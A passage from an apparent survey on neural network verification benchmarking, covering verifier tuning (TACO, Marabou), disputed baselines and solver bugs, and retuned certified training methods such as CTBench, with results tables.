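A search program can also tune a verifier on the problem it is about to solve. Wu and colleagues' procedure, TACO, splits an instance into thousands of smaller ones, called cubes, and uses some of them to choose settings for the rest. They tested it with Marabou on two sets of problems. In the 259 AltLoop instances, the verifier must determine whether a robot's navigation network can get stuck in an endless loop. In the 235 NAP instances, it must determine whether a particular pattern of active neurons guarantees a particular classification.

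For each instance, Marabou created 4,096 cubes. TACO then collected 30 cubes of moderate difficulty and compared strategies on them by the number of splits, which, unlike running time, stays the same when a run is repeated. If a strategy beat the default, TACO checked it on 15 harder cubes before using it on the remaining cubes.

One of the two settings controls how often Marabou splits a neuron's range instead of an input's range, and the other sets the rule for choosing the neuron.

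On AltLoop, TACO found a new strategy for 53 of the 259 instances. Wu and colleagues conclude that the default was already reasonable for most of the set. That is plausible, but not all of the other 206 instances support it. TACO solved dozens of them while still collecting cubes, often by finding a counterexample, so it never compared strategies on those.

On the 53 instances with a new strategy, total running time fell by 44%, from 46,761 to 26,161 seconds. Every new strategy split inputs less often, and 45 stopped splitting them altogether. These networks have at most 20 inputs, but the usual advice is to split inputs when a network has few of them. α,β-CROWN's developers also chose input splitting for ACAS Xu. The number of inputs alone is apparently not enough to choose the right kind of splitting.

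The gain varied a lot from one instance to the next. One AltLoop instance went from 708 seconds to 148 when Marabou stopped splitting inputs. Another went from 23 seconds with the default strategy to 40, because learning the new strategy took 22 seconds.

This comparison gave each run eight cores and one hour, and all 259 AltLoop instances were solved both with and without TACO. Total time fell by 29% with TACO, but a table that counted only solved instances would show no difference.

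On NAP, TACO found no new strategy for any of the 235 instances, yet it solved 216 of them, while the same procedure without TACO solved 163. With a single core and four hours per instance, TACO solved 209 and Marabou's default sequential mode solved 113.

Wu and colleagues traced this gain to the order of the search. The plain procedure finishes each cube before starting the next. While collecting cubes, TACO gives each one a small budget and leaves the hard ones for later. Suppose nine cubes take 1,000 seconds each to decide, and a tenth, which comes last, contains a counterexample that Marabou would find in 5 seconds. The plain procedure needs 9,005 seconds to find it. With a budget of 10 seconds per cube, the search needs at most 95.

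This order helps on NAP because nearly all of its properties are false. TACO and Marabou's own parallel mode solved 230 of the 235 instances between them, and all 230 had counterexamples. The parallel mode, which splits hard cubes further instead of finishing them, solved 216 instances without tuning. A reader who saw only the totals could easily credit the learned settings with a gain that came from a different search order.

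Marabou's modes also sometimes gave conflicting results. In the detailed AltLoop results, the parallel mode reported a counterexample on at least two instances that the cube runs, both with and without TACO, had proved, so one of the answers must be wrong in each case. Rounding errors near the boundary of the property are a possible cause.

### Tuning the bounds for sigmoid networks

Some settings affect how tight each bound is, which matters for networks that use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), instead of ReLU. To bound a sigmoid from below, a verifier can use a tangent, a straight line that touches the curve at one point. Where z is negative, the curve bends upwards and any tangent lies below it, so the verifier can choose the point of contact.

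Suppose a verifier must prove that w = σ(x) - 0.2x - 0.45 is positive for x between -2 and 0. If it bounds σ(x) from below with its tangent at x = -2, the lower bound on w is -0.12. The tangent at x = 0 gives -0.05, and the tangent at x = -1 gives about 0.016, which completes the proof.

*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions* (2024) chooses bounding lines with a simple search and uses automated algorithm configuration to adapt that search to the given verification problem. This improved the average global lower bound by 25% over the best existing method on several common robustness benchmarks. The global lower bound is the guaranteed minimum for the network's output, and the verifier has a proof when this bound is above zero.

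A better bound adds a proof only if it moves an instance from below zero to above zero. A 25% improvement from -0.40 to -0.30 leaves the instance undecided, and a 25% improvement from 0.10 to 0.125 adds no proof because the verifier already had one. Bounds that are 25% better therefore need not produce 25% more proofs, and the actual increase depends on how many instances were just below zero before.

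The figure also reflects the state of the field in 2024. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN handles sigmoid and similar functions, optimizes its bounds by gradient ascent and can split on such functions during branch and bound. The same search would probably add less to a tool that already has these features.

### When defaults are good enough

Defaults solve about as many instances as tuned settings when a benchmark is easy. On ACAS Xu, Venus's portfolio cut the average CPU time by a factor of three but solved only one instance that the default had missed. On mnistnet, MIPVerify's default left 157 of 10,000 instances undecided, so tuning could not have raised the count by much.

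Tuning also gains little when the instances are far too hard. König could not tune MIPVerify on ACAS Xu because the default configuration timed out on more than 80% of the instances, and every other configuration that SMAC tried on those instances also timed out. When every run times out, a search program has no basis for choosing one configuration over another.

A third case is a benchmark whose instances have little in common. A single tuned configuration may be no better than the default on such a benchmark, even if the best configuration for each instance is hundreds of times faster. A tuned portfolio can still do much better than the default, but that compares several configurations running at once with a single one.

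Defaults do badly when the instances resemble one another but differ from the problems the developers chose the defaults for. The clearest measurement is still from Duong and colleagues, who ran α,β-CROWN with and without its developers' configuration files and found a gap of about 17 percentage points. That gap is much larger than most of the gains in solved instances that König found, probably because the files change the kind of search as well as its details.

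An automated search might find better settings than those files contain. Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos studied automated configuration of α,β-CROWN in a paper for SAIV 2026, a symposium on AI verification, but only two references to this work seem to be freely available. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) lists the paper as pages 232 to 253 of the proceedings, and the COSEAL program includes a related poster by the same two researchers, without an abstract. Neither reference gives a result.

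The measurements above don't show whether a particular published ranking is wrong, because each study tuned a tool and compared it with itself. To test a ranking, someone would have to tune both tools on the paper's own benchmark with the same budget.

The mnistnet data in König's tables come closest to such a test. MIPVerify left 157 instances undecided with Gurobi's defaults and 138 with the portfolio, while Venus left 163 undecided with the defaults and 58 with the portfolio. A paper that tuned only one of the two verifiers would report a win for that verifier, by 138 to 163 if it tuned MIPVerify or 58 to 157 if it tuned Venus.

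These numbers don't show which tool is better, because MIPVerify had 38,400 seconds of CPU time for each instance and Venus had 14,400. The two tools also seem to have solved slightly different problems, since MIPVerify's results imply that at most 70.14% of the images have an adversarial example, while Venus found one for at least 70.61%.

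## Which comparisons have been disputed or corrected?

Few disputes over verifier baselines are on the public record, and the strength of the evidence varies. A reviewer's question shows only that one informed reader had doubts. A developer who objects knows the tool well but also has a stake in how it looks. An error is demonstrated when somebody traces its cause or the tool's developers confirm it.

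### Reluplex and Planet on a common benchmark

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran several verifiers on the same problems and called this the first experimental comparison of such methods. They compared new branch and bound methods with the existing tools Reluplex and Planet, which, like Marabou, treat verification as a constraint satisfaction problem. The best of the new methods, BaBSB, splits the input range and uses a quick bound to choose which input to split.

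Each tool had one processor core and two hours per property. Reluplex, the best existing tool on the ACAS networks, solved 149 of 188 properties (79.26%). BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour and reached Reluplex's final score in about a hundredth of the time.

Bunel and colleagues used the public versions of both tools and wrote software to convert problems between their input formats. Reluplex did not support max-pooling, so they rewrote each maximum of two values as

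max(a, b) = ReLU(a - b) + ReLU(b - l) + l,

where l is a lower limit on b. This takes two ReLUs for each pair of values, but the second one is always active, so a verifier with good bounds never has to split it. The conversion did no visible harm. On CollisionDetection, the benchmark with max-pooling, Reluplex was among the fastest tools.

Reluplex and Planet call the free linear programming library GLPK, while all the other methods in the comparison call Gurobi. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), an extended follow-up, describes Gurobi as potentially faster and reminds readers to take "this key difference" into account. Neither paper ran the two older tools on Gurobi, so the size of their handicap is unknown.

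BaBSB would probably keep much of its lead if Reluplex used a faster library. On a sample of 20 ACAS properties, BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per subproblem and Reluplex took 0.30. BaBSB won because it needed far fewer subproblems, and that number does not depend on the library's speed. Still, Reluplex gets through about 24,000 subproblems in two hours. A library ten times faster would let it search up to 240,000, which might settle some of the 39 properties it missed.

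The comparison between BaBSB and BaB, a simpler version, avoids this problem because the two differ only in how they choose which input to split. BaBSB's method reduced the number of subproblems by about a factor of ten.

### A reviewer questions Gurobi's counterexamples

The 500 CollisionDetection properties concern a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. They come from a search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same, so some of them are barely true or barely false.

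The simplest baseline, BlackBox, passes the network's equations directly to Gurobi. BlackBox returned some counterexamples that did not violate the property, and Bunel and colleagues counted those cases as unsolved.

In the public NIPS reviews of *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), the first reviewer found a solver's invalid counterexamples "somewhat disturbing". The reviewer estimated from the plot that they affected about 12% of properties, or some 60, and wrote that numerical problems in such solvers are well known but an error rate above 10% is unheard of.

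The reviewer suspected that the encoding was the problem. Solvers like Gurobi cannot express "less than zero", only "at most zero", and the paper did not make clear whether an output of exactly zero counted as a counterexample. The reviewer suggested using Gurobi to search for outputs of at most -0.001 instead, and wondered whether the problem affected other findings.

The explanation in the paper's supplement largely matches the reviewer's guess. Gurobi only had to find an input with an output of at most zero, so it stopped as soon as it found one whose output was exactly zero. Large constants in the encoding then made some of these solutions invalid.

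Suppose a mixed integer program contains the constraint r ≤ u·d, where r is a ReLU's output, u is 1,000, and d should be 0 when the neuron is inactive. If the solver accepts d = 0.00001 as zero, r can be as large as 0.01 although the real neuron outputs 0. An error of this size can make the solver's version of the network output zero when the real network's output is slightly positive.

Bunel and colleagues also compared four formulations of the mixed integer program for their other Gurobi baseline, which they had written themselves because no open-source implementation was available.

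| Variant | Constants in the ReLU constraints | Source of the bounds | Gurobi's task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Separate lower and upper bounds | Interval arithmetic | Find any solution | False counterexamples on CollisionDetection; much slower than the others on ACAS |
| Planet-symfeasible | One constant for both | Linear programs | Find any solution | False counterexamples; worse on ACAS than the two variants below |
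| Planet-feasible | Separate lower and upper bounds | Linear programs | Find any solution | False counterexamples |
| Planet-opt | Separate lower and upper bounds | Linear programs | Minimize the output, stop at a negative value | Solved all of CollisionDetection |

Using a single constant instead of separate lower and upper bounds loosens the relaxation. Suppose a ReLU has output r and an input z between -1 and 9, and the solver relaxes the binary variable d to any value between 0 and 1. With separate bounds, the constraints at z = -1 are r ≤ 9d and r ≤ -d, which force r to its correct value of 0. With the single constant 9, they are r ≤ 9d and r ≤ 8 - 9d, which allow r to be as large as 4.

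Bunel and colleagues used Planet-opt in the main comparison, under the name MIPplanet, so this baseline got the best of four configurations. The 0.001 margin that the reviewer suggested would miss real counterexamples with outputs between -0.001 and 0, and minimizing the output avoids this problem. This matters for CollisionDetection, where small differences decide some properties.

After the authors responded, the reviewer thanked them for the clarifications and asked them to move some explanations from the supplement into the paper. The second reviewer wanted the new methods compared with stronger baselines and proposed the solver SCIP because it comes with many branching rules that its developers have already tuned and debugged.

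The false counterexamples did not change the main ranking. Bunel and colleagues observed no errors on ACAS, where BaBSB had its large lead. On CollisionDetection, all of BlackBox's errors were on properties that really are false, so a table that counted only verdicts would have marked those answers correct despite the wrong counterexamples.

According to the 2019 follow-up, BlackBox also minimizes the output, yet its results there still include several incorrect counterexamples. It is unclear whether this change failed to fix the problem or the plot shows an older run.

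### Which published tools had bugs?

In the first version of their paper, Bunel and colleagues also reported that the comparison had revealed implementation bugs in published methods. The later version does not repeat this claim or name the bugs. The false counterexamples it explains came from the Gurobi baselines, which the team encoded itself, not from Reluplex or Planet.

The follow-up includes TwinStream, a set of 81 properties that the researchers constructed to be true. Reluplex wrongly reported counterexamples for several of them, and the researchers counted those properties as unsolved. This may be one of the bugs that the first version referred to. The published results do not show whether the fault lies in Reluplex or in the software that converted the networks for it.

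Whatever the cause, correcting for it did not help the new methods. MIPplanet, the baseline the team had written for itself, beat all other methods on TwinStream. BaBSB and BaB, which split inputs, did worst.

### The 2017 winner on larger networks

The follow-up also tested the methods on two digit classifiers, one with 1,226 ReLUs and one with 4,804. BaBSB, which did best on ACAS, did much worse than MIPplanet on these classifiers, because the computation it needs for each decision grows with the number of inputs, and they have 784 inputs instead of five.

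The researchers first ran every method for 100 seconds on the properties that MIPplanet could solve in that time. The verifiers Reluplex, Planet and Neurify solved none of them, so the researchers dropped these tools and continued with MIPplanet, ERAN and BaBSR, a new method that splits neurons. This saved a lot of computing time, but a short test on easy properties can exclude a tool that starts slowly and does better later.

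BaBSR had the best overall result on both networks, though MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the smaller one. The researchers suspect that BaBSR's rule for choosing neurons becomes unreliable after many splits. Each linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than 2 seconds on the larger one, so the one-hour limit allowed about 21,000 programs on the smaller network and fewer than 1,800 on the larger. If the researchers are right, a longer limit might have reduced BaBSR's lead on the larger network too.

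The baselines' settings also affected the ranking. For ERAN, the researchers used the method and 10-second solver limit its developers recommended, kept the other defaults, and limited it to one processor core. For MIPplanet, they replaced its usual bounds with BaBSR's looser ones because the usual bounds took too much computation on networks of this size.

ERAN performed worse than MIPplanet on the smaller network but better on the larger one. The researchers think this may be because ERAN uses its own bounds, which may be tighter. If so, MIPplanet might have done better on the larger network with ERAN's bounds, and its ranking partly reflects the researchers' choice of bounds.

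No one seems to have publicly objected to any of this. The follow-up is still the clearest case of a rerun changing a ranking, and the change came mostly from new benchmarks. The 2017 result was correct for small networks with few inputs, but it would have misled a reader who took it as a general ranking of verifiers.

### Bugs in Marabou, ERAN and Neurify

*DeepGalaxy* (2022), a program that tests verifiers by exploring a two-dimensional input space, found two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. By the time of publication, the verifiers' developers had confirmed two of the five and fixed one. The only evidence for the three unconfirmed bugs comes from the testers, who inspected each by hand before reporting it.

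ERAN and Neurify had both been baselines in the 2019 follow-up, but a bug in a tool doesn't necessarily make a particular table wrong. The bug may affect only an unusual type of network, or a version of the code that the paper did not use. Someone would have to rerun the old comparison with the repaired tool to find out, and there is little incentive to do so, because by then most researchers have moved on to newer verifiers.

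### NeuralSAT's objection to tuning

In 2024, developers of new verifiers began to present their competitors' need for tuning as a weakness. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) introduces the verifier VeriStable and compares it with five others, using the competition's scoring and benchmarks that reflect its problems. VeriStable ranked at the top. The paper also says that several of the baselines need hyperparameter tuning, although the scoring did not take this into account. VeriStable ran with the same two values, k = 64 and n = 4,000, on all benchmarks.

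Using the same values everywhere limits how much a tool can gain from tuning but does not rule out tuning, since whoever chose 64 and 4,000 could have relied on results from the same benchmarks.

NeuralSAT's developers write on their code page that their tool needs no parameter tuning, while others such as α,β-CROWN need a lot of it to work well. They call this tuning a huge engineering effort that researchers often ignore.

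In the rerun by Duong and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved far fewer instances with its defaults than with its developers' configuration files, which supports the factual part of this claim. With those files, it was about level with NeuralSAT, so a tool's need for tuning is weak evidence of how strong it is with the right settings.

Both sides have a reasonable case. Comparing defaults measures how well a tool works without adjustment, which matters a lot to someone with an unfamiliar network. But running α,β-CROWN without its published settings is not how its developers intended it to be used. NeuralSAT's built-in rules for choosing a method are also a form of tuning, done in the code instead of a configuration file.

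The disagreement is over what a comparison should measure, and neither side has shown that the other published a false number.

### A bug shared by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT

Most problems with baselines make a tool look weaker than it is, but *SoundnessBench* (2024) exposed an error that could make a tool look stronger. The benchmark contains networks for which its creators already know a counterexample to the property being verified, so any verifier that claims to have proved that property must be wrong.

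The test revealed wrong results from both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with their mean. The researchers traced the errors to auto_LiRPA, the bounding library that both tools use. The library computed bounds as if the window's width (the kernel size) always equaled the distance the window moves at each step (the stride). When the two differed, the bounds were unsound and the library gave no warning.

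For example, averaging the values 0, 0 and 4 over a window of two values that moves by one gives 0 and 2. If a program assumes that the window moves by two, only the first position fits, and the only average is 0. The program could then "prove" that no average exceeds 1, which is false.

This is a demonstrated error, which auto_LiRPA's developers fixed with the help of the test cases. It affects only networks with average pooling in which the stride and kernel size differ. On benchmarks with such networks, it could have raised both tools' scores and made a sound competitor that ran out of time on the same instances look worse. How many published results it affected is unknown.

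The case also weakens a common check on results, agreement between two verifiers, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT relied on the same code and would have agreed on a false proof.

A clean result on such a test also needs some caution, because a verifier that times out returns no false result and so passes without showing that its bounds are correct. Although the benchmark's networks are fairly small, the verifiers proved only a modest share of its regular instances.

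### Why are there so few public disputes?

These cases are probably a small part of the disagreements that have occurred. When developers see a poor result for their tool in a preprint, the easiest response is to email the authors. If the authors agree, they correct the table in the next version, and readers of that version never learn that it changed. Revisions can remove this kind of information, as when Bunel and colleagues later left out the bugs they had first announced.

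Other disputes were raised in peer review, where readers cannot fully see them. CAV, the conference on computer-aided verification where Reluplex appeared, does not publish its reviews. NIPS published the reviews of Bunel and colleagues' paper but not the authors' response, so readers can see that the first reviewer accepted the clarifications but not what they were. Conferences like NIPS also tend to publish reviews of accepted papers only, so a paper rejected for an unfair baseline would not appear in the public reviews.

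Developers often record bug fixes with their code, but they rarely list the papers that used the faulty version. They also have little reason to contest an old table of results once they have released a better version of their tool, since their next paper can report the new numbers.

The lack of a public objection is therefore weak evidence that a comparison was fair. Reruns are much better documented in certified training. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev criticized that field's "systematically under-tuned hyperparameters" and retuned the earlier methods.

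## What happened when certified training baselines were retuned?

Two teams have retuned the older certified training methods, but nobody seems to have retuned verifiers on the same scale. Papers on certified training report certified accuracy, also called verified accuracy, alongside natural accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly.

Certified accuracy depends on the training settings, which determine the network, and on the verifier and its settings, which determine how many of the network's robust images are proved robust. The true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and adversarial accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example.

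### Four training methods

IBP training, the oldest of the four methods, computes interval bounds over all allowed inputs and trains the network on the worst output within those bounds. CROWN-IBP uses tighter linear bounds for the last step of the bound computation. SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), runs an attack to find an adversarial example and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP, introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), trains on a weighted sum of the losses from interval bounds and from an adversarial example.

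The small network from earlier, y = 1.5 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) with x between -1 and 1, never outputs less than 0.5, but interval bounds over the whole range guarantee only -0.5. IBP training would therefore push hard to change the network even though it is already robust. With a box a tenth as wide, SABR would compute bounds only for x between 0.8 and 1, where the interval bound is exactly 0.5, and would have much less reason to change anything. The drawback is that a verifier that uses interval bounds without splitting can't prove the network robust at test time.

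### How much came from the verifier?

Mao and colleagues measured this effect at ε = 2/255 on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They certified each network with interval bounds, with linear bounds, and with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses branch and bound.

| Training method | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
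| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The ranking under interval bounds is the reverse of the ranking under MN-BaB. The newer methods produce more robust networks, but only a strong verifier can show this. The main reason is probably that more of their ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, and a verifier may have to split each of them. In *Certified Training*, interval bounds left 1.18% of ReLUs undetermined in an IBP-trained network and 3.67% in a SABR-trained one.

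A stronger verifier adds little for IBP-trained networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports error rates at ε = 0.1 of 2.92% with interval bounds and 2.23% with mixed integer programming.

Papers often copied their baselines' numbers from earlier publications. At ε = 2/255, the main table in the SABR paper reports a certified accuracy of 62.84% for SABR and 53.97% for CROWN-IBP. The SABR figure was measured with MN-BaB, while the CROWN-IBP figure was copied from a publication that had used interval bounds. In an appendix, the paper evaluates the published CROWN-IBP network with MN-BaB and reports 58.19%, against 62.57% for SABR. The lead fell from 8.9 percentage points to 4.4, so about half of it came from the difference in verifiers. The comparison is approximate, because the published network's natural accuracy did not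 match the reported figure.

No verifier could have removed the rest of SABR's lead, because an attack succeeded on enough images to limit the CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy to 59.58%, three points below SABR's.

Switching between strong verifiers changes much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with the verifier OVAL on CIFAR-10 and found that one certified an image and the other did not in only 15 of 10,000 cases at ε = 2/255, and in nine at 8/255.

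### CTBench: one code base and one verifier

CTBench (Mao and colleagues, 2024; current version ICML 2025) is a library and benchmark that puts six certified training methods into the same code, with the same seven-layer network, a common training schedule for each benchmark, and the same certification procedure. The procedure tries interval and linear bounds first, then runs MN-BaB on the remaining images for up to 1,000 seconds each. Mao and colleagues chose each method's settings by grid search over candidate values.

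They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's values using statistics of the current batch of images.

The main example of a shrinking lead is the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset at ε = 0.3. In the literature, IBP had a certified accuracy of 93.10% and the best newer methods had 93.62%. After retuning, IBP had 93.80% and the best newer method, TAPS, had 93.95%. The lead over IBP fell from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points, and IBP's error rate went from 8.15% higher than the best method's to 2.48% higher.

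Even that remaining difference is doubtful. When Mao and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, IBP averaged 93.82% and TAPS 93.90%, with standard deviations of about 0.1. They also say that earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. If results are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the standard deviation is 0.28, reporting the best result adds about 0.24 points, half the lead over IBP reported in the MTL-IBP paper.

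It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the settings and how much from the corrected code. For IBP on MNIST, the old settings gave 93.18% in the new code and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so tuning accounts for most of the gain. But Mao and colleagues argue that the two effects can't be separated in general, because the corrections allow settings that did not work before.

For IBP at ε = 2/255, the published certified accuracy was 52.85%, measured with interval bounds. The retuned network reaches 54.22% with interval bounds and 55.99% with MN-BaB, so an estimated 1.37 points of the gain came from training and 1.77 from the verifier.

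The same calculation doesn't work for CROWN-IBP. Its retuned network does worse than the published figure under interval bounds (49.92% against 53.97%) but better under MN-BaB, probably because the researchers tuned it for the stronger verifier. SABR and MTL-IBP already had results from strong verifiers, so their gains of about one percentage point must come almost entirely from training.

CTBench did not find the best settings for every old method. The SABR paper certified an existing CROWN-IBP network at 58.19% without retraining it. That is a percentage point higher than CTBench's retuned CROWN-IBP network, which also has lower natural accuracy. The two networks may differ in architecture, but a benchmark meant to strengthen the baselines should at least match what was already available.

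### The 2026 study: comparing whole fronts

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, by Konstantin Kaulen, Hadar Shavit and Holger Hoos, argues against comparing methods at a single setting. Settings that raise certified accuracy often lower natural accuracy. MTL-IBP's original results at ε = 2/255 were 80.11% natural and 63.24% certified accuracy, while CTBench got 78.82% and 64.41%. Neither result is better on both measures, and a paper can make its method look strong by choosing which trade-off to report.

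Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration is at least as good on both natural and certified accuracy and better on one. Three of their SABR configurations are on the front, with natural and certified accuracies of 83.10% and 60.03%, 81.96% and 64.11%, and 79.90% and 64.49%. The original SABR result, 79.24% and 62.84%, is not, because the second and third configurations beat it on both measures.

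To find the fronts, they used Bayesian optimisation of the kind SMAC does, choosing each new configuration by how much the optimiser's model predicted it would extend the front. They ran three searches of 100 configurations for each method on each benchmark, covering general settings such as the learning rate as well as method-specific ones. Verifying every network fully would have taken too long, so the searches used bounds that were quick to compute. They ran α,β-CROWN only on networks from the resulting fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

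The table gives MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy, in percentage points, using each method's configuration with the highest certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of larger images.

| Benchmark | Lead over | Original papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| | SABR | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
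| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| | SABR | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | IBP | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 8.2 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| | SABR | 5.6 | 6.8 | 1.8 |

At small ε, MTL-IBP kept most of its lead over IBP through both rounds of retuning, so the claim that newer methods lose much of their advantage is too broad. At ε = 8/255, its leads over IBP and SABR were below one point even before retuning. That is close to the noise, and Kaulen and colleagues count only differences above 0.5 points as significant.

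The ranking changed most between the two newest methods, MTL-IBP and SABR. Before the 2026 retuning, MTL-IBP led on Tiny ImageNet by almost nine points in natural accuracy and 5.6 in certified accuracy. After it, SABR's most certifiable network has slightly higher natural accuracy than MTL-IBP's, 40.61% against 39.75%, and trails by 1.8 points in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is the better choice for natural accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP are also on the combined front because they give the strongest guarantees at high natural accuracy.

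CTBench missed this because its search did not include the right values. For the size of SABR's box relative to ε, it tried only the published ratio, 0.4 on Tiny ImageNet, and larger ones. The best configurations from 2026 use ratios of 0.001 to 0.002. They also train with a larger ε than the one used for testing, which CTBench did not try on this benchmark, so the ratio may not explain the whole gain.

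The older methods had a similar problem. IBP originally had a weight that gradually shifted training from the ordinary loss to the certified one, but later papers dropped it as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues put it back into the search and found it was among the most important settings. Some of CROWN-IBP's improvement on CIFAR-10 may also come from leaving out loss fusion, a shortcut CTBench used to save computation.

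Code differences probably explain little of this. Kaulen and colleagues trained with the published settings in their own code, and their results were mostly similar to or somewhat worse than the published ones.

Their protocol also has two weaknesses. First, they tuned on the test images, as is common in the field. When they instead tuned at ε = 2/255 on a validation set taken from the training images, every front got worse. They take this as evidence that earlier results were inflated, although holding back a fifth of the training images may also have hurt the networks. Second, their search used bounds that take little compute. For MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255, the ranking of the front's ten configurations under these bounds had a correlation of only 0.33 with their ranking under α,β-CROWN. The search may therefore have missed good MTL-IBP networks that only a strong verifier can certify, which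 would make the method's lead look smaller than it is.

### What carries over to verifier papers?

In both fields, picking the best of several results and copying the baseline's number inflate a new method's lead. The Tiny ImageNet result also has a direct parallel in verification, where tuning α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu without letting it split inputs would probably miss its best configurations, however long the search ran.

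The sizes of these effects do not carry over to verifier tuning, because retraining changes the network. A verifier can only prove what is already true of the network. An ideal verifier could add at most 0.11 points to MN-BaB's result on the IBP-trained network in the first table, and at most 3.28 on the MTL-IBP network. Retraining is not bound by this limit, and it raised SABR's result on Tiny ImageNet from 20.46% to 28.86%. A verifier's settings affect its running time and how many instances it leaves undecided. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) measured both when it compared several branching strategies on two fixed networks.

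Using the same verifier settings for all networks can still favor some training methods. Kaulen and colleagues kept α,β-CROWN's standard configuration except for the batch size, so that no training method would benefit from the choice. But SABR and MTL-IBP networks depend much more on the verifier than IBP networks do, so a weak configuration would hurt them most. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reused an earlier paper's MN-BaB settings, which keeps results comparable but may suit some networks better than others.

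We can also infer little about verifier benchmarks from the close agreement between MN-BaB and OVAL. Certified accuracy is measured over all 10,000 test images, but on the IBP-trained network, only about 150 remain undecided after excluding those that the network misclassifies, an attack breaks, or linear bounds verify. Two verifiers could perform very differently on those 150 and still differ by less than two percentage points in certified accuracy. A benchmark of such hard images would show the difference clearly, and so would one that needs a different kind of search, as α,β-CROWN's results with and without its developers' files did.

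## Which configuration of a competitor's tool should a paper run?

Researchers evaluating a new verifier can run a baseline with its default settings, with the settings its developers published for the benchmark, with settings they get by asking the developers, or with settings found by an automated search with the same budget for every tool. They can also build their new method into the baseline's own code, so that both versions share all other settings.

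The choice depends on what the paper claims. Default settings are suitable for showing how well a tool works without adjustment, but a paper claiming that a new algorithm beats the best existing one needs a well-configured baseline.

### The practitioner's view: 79 networks with default settings

The main case for default settings comes from König, Bosman and colleagues in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024; reprinted in König's thesis). They argue that practitioners may be unable to tune a verifier, while developers in a competition see the benchmarks beforehand and can adapt their code and settings. They consider both perspectives valid and chose the practitioner's.

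The researchers chose complete verifiers that had ranked in the top five of the 2021 or 2022 competition or that worked with the conversion program DNNV, and left out those with a newer replacement. This left five CPU tools and three GPU tools. The 79 networks came from earlier verification papers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. For each network, the researchers checked local robustness on 100 images, first at ε = 0.012 and then at eight other values between 0.004 and 0.04. Every tool had an hour per instance. The CPU tools had one core and 3 GB of memory, and the GPU tools had a card with 11 GB.

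The table covers the 50 ReLU networks without max-pooling at ε = 0.012, which gives 2,500 instances for each dataset. The tool listed as β-CROWN is what the thesis calls αβ-CROWN.

| Verifier | Runs on | MNIST: solved | MNIST: timeouts | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 1,757 | 307 | 521 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 906 | 400 | 300 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 452 | 915 | 70 |
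| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 697 | 841 | 59 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 0 | 2,332 | 0 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 2 | 1,828 | 20 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 96 | 1,639 | 31 |

No verifier was best on every benchmark. β-CROWN performed best on MNIST, and BaDNB performed best on CIFAR-10. nnenum almost matched the best CPU tool on MNIST but solved almost none of the CIFAR-10 instances. On MNIST networks with the smooth tanh function, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 instances on a single core, while β-CROWN solved 319.

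König and colleagues also measured how much each tool adds to the others. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that no other tool solves. Its Shapley value is the average number of instances it adds, taken over every order in which the tools could join a portfolio. Suppose tools A and B solve the same 60 instances and tool C solves 10 different ones. The marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 10, while the Shapley values are 30, 30 and 10 because A and B share the credit for their 60. On the MNIST networks in the table, β-CROWN solved the most instances of the three GPU tools, but other tools also solved nearly all of them, so its share of the marginal contributions was 0.00, compared with 0.69 for MN-BaB.

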